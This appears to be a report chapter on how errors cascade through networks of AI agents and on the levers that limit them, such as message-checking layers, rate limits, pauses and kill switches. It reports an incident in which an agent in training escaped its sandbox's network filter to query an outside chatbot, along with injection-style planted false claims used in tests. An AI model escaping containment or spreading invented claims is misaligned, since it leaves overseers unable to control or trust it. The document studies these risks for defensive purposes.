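R changes when the links between agents change. If an agent has a 0.2 chance of passing an error to each of four contacts, R is 0.8. Two more contacts raise it to 1.2, and the error can then spread without limit. A company may gain such contacts without deciding to add them. Reid and colleagues warn in a 2026 report that a service built for human customers acquires an independently run agent as soon as one customer sends an AI agent instead. Xie and colleagues' indicator, R = βρ(A)/δ, treats links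 and responses as fixed, and they describe it as a heuristic and "not a deployment guarantee".

The harm done by each case can depend on how many others there are. In the overload example, the system of ten servers kept working after two failed, but when a third failed, the rest did too. Multiplying the average number of failures by a fixed amount of harm per failure would miss that sudden increase.

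When agents have thresholds, a low R reliably predicts limited spread only for small seeds. In Baumann and Starnini's sparse network, R among the agents that one contact could tip was at most 0.33 for the post about defunding the police. With that R, the formula predicts that a seed of 18.7 per cent of agents will reach about 28 per cent. It reached half the network, because many agents that had not shared the post after one contact did so after several had. A common cause can create a seed that large in one step, for example when every agent on the same model misreads the same message.

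A company therefore also needs limits that work whatever R is. If the purchasing agent can spend at most $5,000 a day without approval, a misread date cannot cost the bicycle maker more than that in rush orders before the next morning.

### Six levers and what they cost

| Lever | Kind of spread it mainly acts on | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer links | Contagion | Corrections and useful news |
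| Checks on messages | Contagion | Time, and true claims that fail the check |
| Spare capacity | Overload, losses on debts | Money for resources that usually stand idle |
| Rate limits | Overload, and contagion if corrections keep their speed | Delays to urgent requests |
| Pauses | Any spread that needs the paused agents to act | All their useful work in the meantime |
| Varied models | Common causes | More testing, and less use of the best model |

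### Fewer links, or links that open later

If an agent has a 0.3 chance of passing an error to each of four contacts, it passes the error to an average of 1.2 contacts (R = 1.2). With two contacts, R falls to 0.6 and the average cascade has 2.5 cases. Niu and colleagues showed that this reduction disappears if the agent sends the same total number of messages to its remaining contacts. In a dense network of agents with thresholds, cutting links can even make a large cascade possible, as in Watts's model.

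Links can also remain open without anyone knowing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company contains its models during research in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from other systems. But *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot.

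Hiding choices for a while can be enough to prevent herding. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents voting on a question give their first answers without seeing one another's, and that the order in which they speak should vary. In the section on imitation, buyers whose own hints were right 70 per cent of the time were right only 75 per cent of the time when they watched the whole market. If the first 11 buyers had to decide without seeing one another's choices, the majority among them would be right 92 per cent of the time, and everyone after them could follow it. However, some of those 11 could have done slightly better by watching the others.

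### Checking messages between agents

Like human review, automatic checks lower R in proportion to the share of errors they stop. The simplest check is a form. Reid and colleagues describe a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight in plain words and leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a form, the booking agent would see that the departure field was empty and ask for the airport. A field that required the month as a word would have stopped the bicycle maker's error at the start. Forms can still fail when two companies use the same field name, such as "deadline", for different things.

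Xie and colleagues built a more thorough check: software that intercepts every message between agents and splits it into single claims. It compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims and their sources. It accepts claims that follow from the record, but if a claim contradicts the record, it blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed rewrites, it drops the claim and lets the rest of the message through.

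The layer's three modes differ in how they treat claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. Speed mode forwards them with a warning label. Balanced mode checks only those that come from hubs, such as agents that summarise others' work, and Strict mode checks them all. For these checks, a language model consults a database of facts.

The researchers tested the layer in three frameworks, one for each of the main network shapes. They planted a false claim in each run, either as a plain message or disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table gives averages over all these settings and includes three alternatives to the layer. Tokens are the pieces of words that language models process. The last two columns count only runs that ended with a usable, uncontaminated result.

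| Method | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Guard that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Guard that checks who hands work to whom | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Tracing layer, Speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Tracing layer, Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
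| Tracing layer, Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

The two guards were crude checks that kept the false claim out of more than three quarters of the results, but largely by stopping the work. The tracing layer returns single claims for correction, so the rest of the work can usually continue. Strict mode used nearly three times as many tokens as Speed mode but protected only five percentage points more of the runs.

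The figure of at least 89 per cent is an average that includes plain false claims, which seldom reached the final result even without a defence. Excluding these claims, the three modes protected 86, 90 and 93 per cent of runs. The weakest result was 58 per cent, for Speed mode in the star-shaped framework LangGraph when the false claim was presented as company policy.

Another test removed parts of the layer one at a time. Without any defence, 2.2 per cent of runs ended free of the false claim. When the layer could block messages but judged them whole instead of claim by claim, it protected 40 per cent of runs. When it could examine messages but not block them or send them back, 3.1 per cent of runs ended free of the claim, although runs with this version used almost five times as many tokens as undefended ones. Similarly, many of Vaid's agents copied cheats that had been labelled "rejected".

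The layer can only be as good as its reference material. Xie and colleagues built the database of facts for these tasks themselves, whereas a bicycle maker may have no independent source for a supplier's new delivery date. If a wrong date got into the confirmed record, the layer could also send the right date back to its sender for contradicting the record. The planted claims were also not reworded to get past the defence, which a determined attacker would try.

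Li and colleagues propose a similar check on changes to each agent's beliefs. It would limit or reject a change that rests on weak evidence but comes with strong pressure to accept it. It might have caught the urgent security fixes in Xie and colleagues' tests, but not the misread date, which came without any pressure.

A message can also change after it has passed a check. Reid and colleagues cite a security finding that anyone could edit existing posts on Moltbook without logging in, so an agent that had vetted a post could not rely on it later.

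### Spare capacity and rate limits

Spare capacity can limit cascades caused by overload, and a firm's cash reserve can limit those caused by losses on debts, but neither stops a false claim from spreading. To survive the loss of five servers instead of two, the group of ten in the overload example would need capacity for twice its normal load, so half of that capacity would be idle on an ordinary day.

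People who check agents' work can also handle only so much. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum number of reviews per person. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The agents then produce less, but reviewers are under less pressure to approve work they have not read.

Rate limits prevent overload by slowing senders. In the earlier example of retries, the servers could not recover once 2,000 rejected senders were retrying every second. If each sender waited ten seconds between attempts, the tipping point would rise to 20,000 senders, though some would wait a few seconds longer than necessary.

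A rate limit may not reduce contagion if it also delays corrections. Suppose an agent passes an error to three others an hour and receives a correction after half an hour on average. It then passes the error to an average of 1.5 agents, so R is 1.5. A limit of one message an hour lowers R to 0.5. But if the limit also delays the correction to an hour and a half, R returns to 1.5 and the same cascade takes longer. Letting corrections skip the queue would avoid this delay, but false claims disguised as corrections could skip it too. When Xie and colleagues disguised a false claim as an urgent security fix and used no defence, it contaminated between 77 and 100 per cent of final results in five of the six frameworks.

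### How quickly a pause has to take effect

A pause gives people time to correct a record. It can also give buyers time to come forward, as may have happened during the trading pause of 2010. If nobody uses the time, the cascade can resume when the pause ends.

Early in a cascade, when most agents are still unaffected, the number of cases multiplies by

2^(t/d)

where t is the time until the pause takes effect and d is the time in which cases double. OpenAI stated in November 2026 that it could stop a research job within 35 seconds. If cases double every 10 seconds, they multiply by 2^3.5 in that time, which is an elevenfold rise.

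| Delay | Doubling every 10 seconds | Doubling every 10 minutes | Doubling every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 11 times | 1.04 times | 1.01 times |
| 30 minutes | Whole network | 8 times | 1.4 times |
| 2.5 hours | Whole network | About 33,000 times | 5.7 times |

The system behind the 35-second figure, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, connects to every job in the company's research infrastructure that runs a model. If the system fails, model output stops. The 35 seconds start when someone or something decides to intervene, so they don't include the time needed to notice the problem and reach that decision.

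In the September incident, that time was much longer. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert. The incident involved only one agent, so it was not a cascade, but a cascade that began with the first query and doubled every 10 minutes would have grown about 75,000-fold by the time staff stopped the run. A halt that took 35 seconds from the staff member's acknowledgement would have limited the growth to threefold, and nearly all of that growth would have happened before anyone gave the order to halt.

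Faster detection costs money. TechSpot reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if staff cannot rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. A cascade that doubled every 10 minutes could grow 64-fold in that hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

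Automatic pauses remove the delay of waiting for a person, but false alarms also trigger them. If a monitor wrongly stops each agent once every 1,000 hours on average, a company running 10,000 agents will have about ten needless stops an hour. That may be acceptable if each stop affects only one agent, but not if it halts the whole company.

Reid and colleagues point out that the helpers an agent has launched can keep running after it stops. They suggest that shutting down an agent should also shut down every helper under it, that agents should expire after a set time, and that operators should cap how many can run at once. An operator who regularly saves copies of a system's state can restore the last good one. But the operator alone cannot undo an order that has reached another company, so trading partners would have to agree on a period in which either can cancel.

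### What varied models can change

Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents all receive every message and run on one model that misreads 1 per cent of them. Each misreading seeds 1,000 cases, which grow to a total of 2,000 at R = 0.5. If the agents are split evenly among five models that make different mistakes, each misreading seeds 200 cases and leads to a total of 400, but misreadings happen five times as often, so the average number of cases is the same.

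Varied models are therefore useful mainly against rare, very large failures. They help most when there is a tipping point between 200 and 1,000 wrong entries, because with varied models no single misreading would reach it. Variety can also help agents catch errors in one another's messages, but in the AI Village, belief in the imaginary mailing list spread even among models from several companies.

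Different models may also share the rule that causes the damage. In Kohli's simulation of AI wealth managers, having ten equal providers did not reduce market-wide falls, but varying the limits at which clients' agents sold did. Before paying for a second model, a company would need to find out whether its agents act alike because of their model or their instructions.

### Who can act when no one owns the network

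A control is useful only to someone who can apply it. In their August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid and colleagues sort controls by how much authority the agents have in common.

| Setting | Who can act | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | Caps on the number of agents, pauses, return to an earlier state |
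| Several organisations under shared rules | Each one for its own agents, and the platform or agreement for what passes between them | Common message forms, quotas, a pause for the whole platform |
| An open network | Each one for its own agents, and beyond that only through voluntary cooperation | Restricting what an agent can connect to, shared identity standards |

A company moves from the first setting to the third when outsiders send their agents to it, even if its own agents stay the same. It can then stop a cascade only within its own systems. The operator of the AI Village eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading invented information, but such a ban works only on the operator's own platform.

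Even where each company could act, acting may not be worth the money. Suppose 100 similar companies can each pay for message checks, and R would fall from 0.9 to 0.8 if all of them did. The average cascade would then shrink from 10 cases to 5. If only one company paid, R would fall only to about 0.899 and the average cascade to 9.9 cases. The other 99 would get almost all of that small benefit, so each company is better off if the others pay.

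Shared limits have the same problem. Reid and colleagues argue that a company whose agents limit their use of a shared resource will lose out to companies whose agents do not. They cite simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a resource such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although they could have sustained it.

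A platform can limit the size of a cascade by enforcing quotas, charging for use, or slowing and then pausing everyone as demand rises. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the exact trigger points secret so that agents cannot plan around them, but this also prevents honest users from planning for a pause. The platform also needs enough data from its members to detect a cascade as it forms, and members may not want to share that data.

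On an open network, nobody can impose such terms. A company can treat every outside message as untrusted, or limit its agents to a short list of known services and give up the rest of the network. The report lists these options and shows where nobody can act. It creates no legal duties, and Reid and colleagues state that it makes no policy recommendations.

### Duties in force and proposals

Some AI companies already have legal duties that are relevant to cascades. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include harm that can spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the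 company's practices match the California law and the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. The framework covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight.

These duties apply to developers of models. The bicycle maker, the booking service and the newsletter did not develop a model, so the duties do not make them responsible for the links through which the wrong date spread.

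Financial markets have had binding rules that can limit cascades for more than a decade. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that requires brokers to check orders against set limits before they reach an exchange, whether a person or a program placed them. Since 2013, US exchanges have paused all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent, except late in the trading day. The EU's MiFID II law, which has applied since 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have risk controls and trading limits, and exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. These rules would also slow AI agents that trade through the same brokers and exchanges. However, the rules act only on orders and prices, so they would not block or correct a false report that leads a thousand agents to sell.

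Rules for stopping AI systems themselves were mostly still proposals in the autumn of 2026. Stan describes two US bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. The AI Emergency Button Act, which one senator blocked in September, would leave that decision to the companies. In California, an order the governor signed on 18 September is in force, but it instructs state officials rather than companies. It tells them to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

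OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, companies that host or offer models, and users to secure the systems they control. This would cover more of the network than the duties on developers do. But a cascade passes between systems with different owners, so even if every owner secured its own system, an error could still spread through messages the systems were allowed to send.

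A kill switch may also fail to reach the whole network. According to Stan, experts point out that large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and that a company may not control all of them. Copies that other organisations operate would keep running.

A shutdown switch that worked could start an overload cascade. Suppose four equally large providers each run at 80 per cent of capacity. If a government shut one down and its customers moved to the other three, each of those would face demand of about 107 per cent of its capacity. A rule requiring that a model can be stopped would therefore also have to require enough spare capacity at other providers, or a plan for which work can wait.
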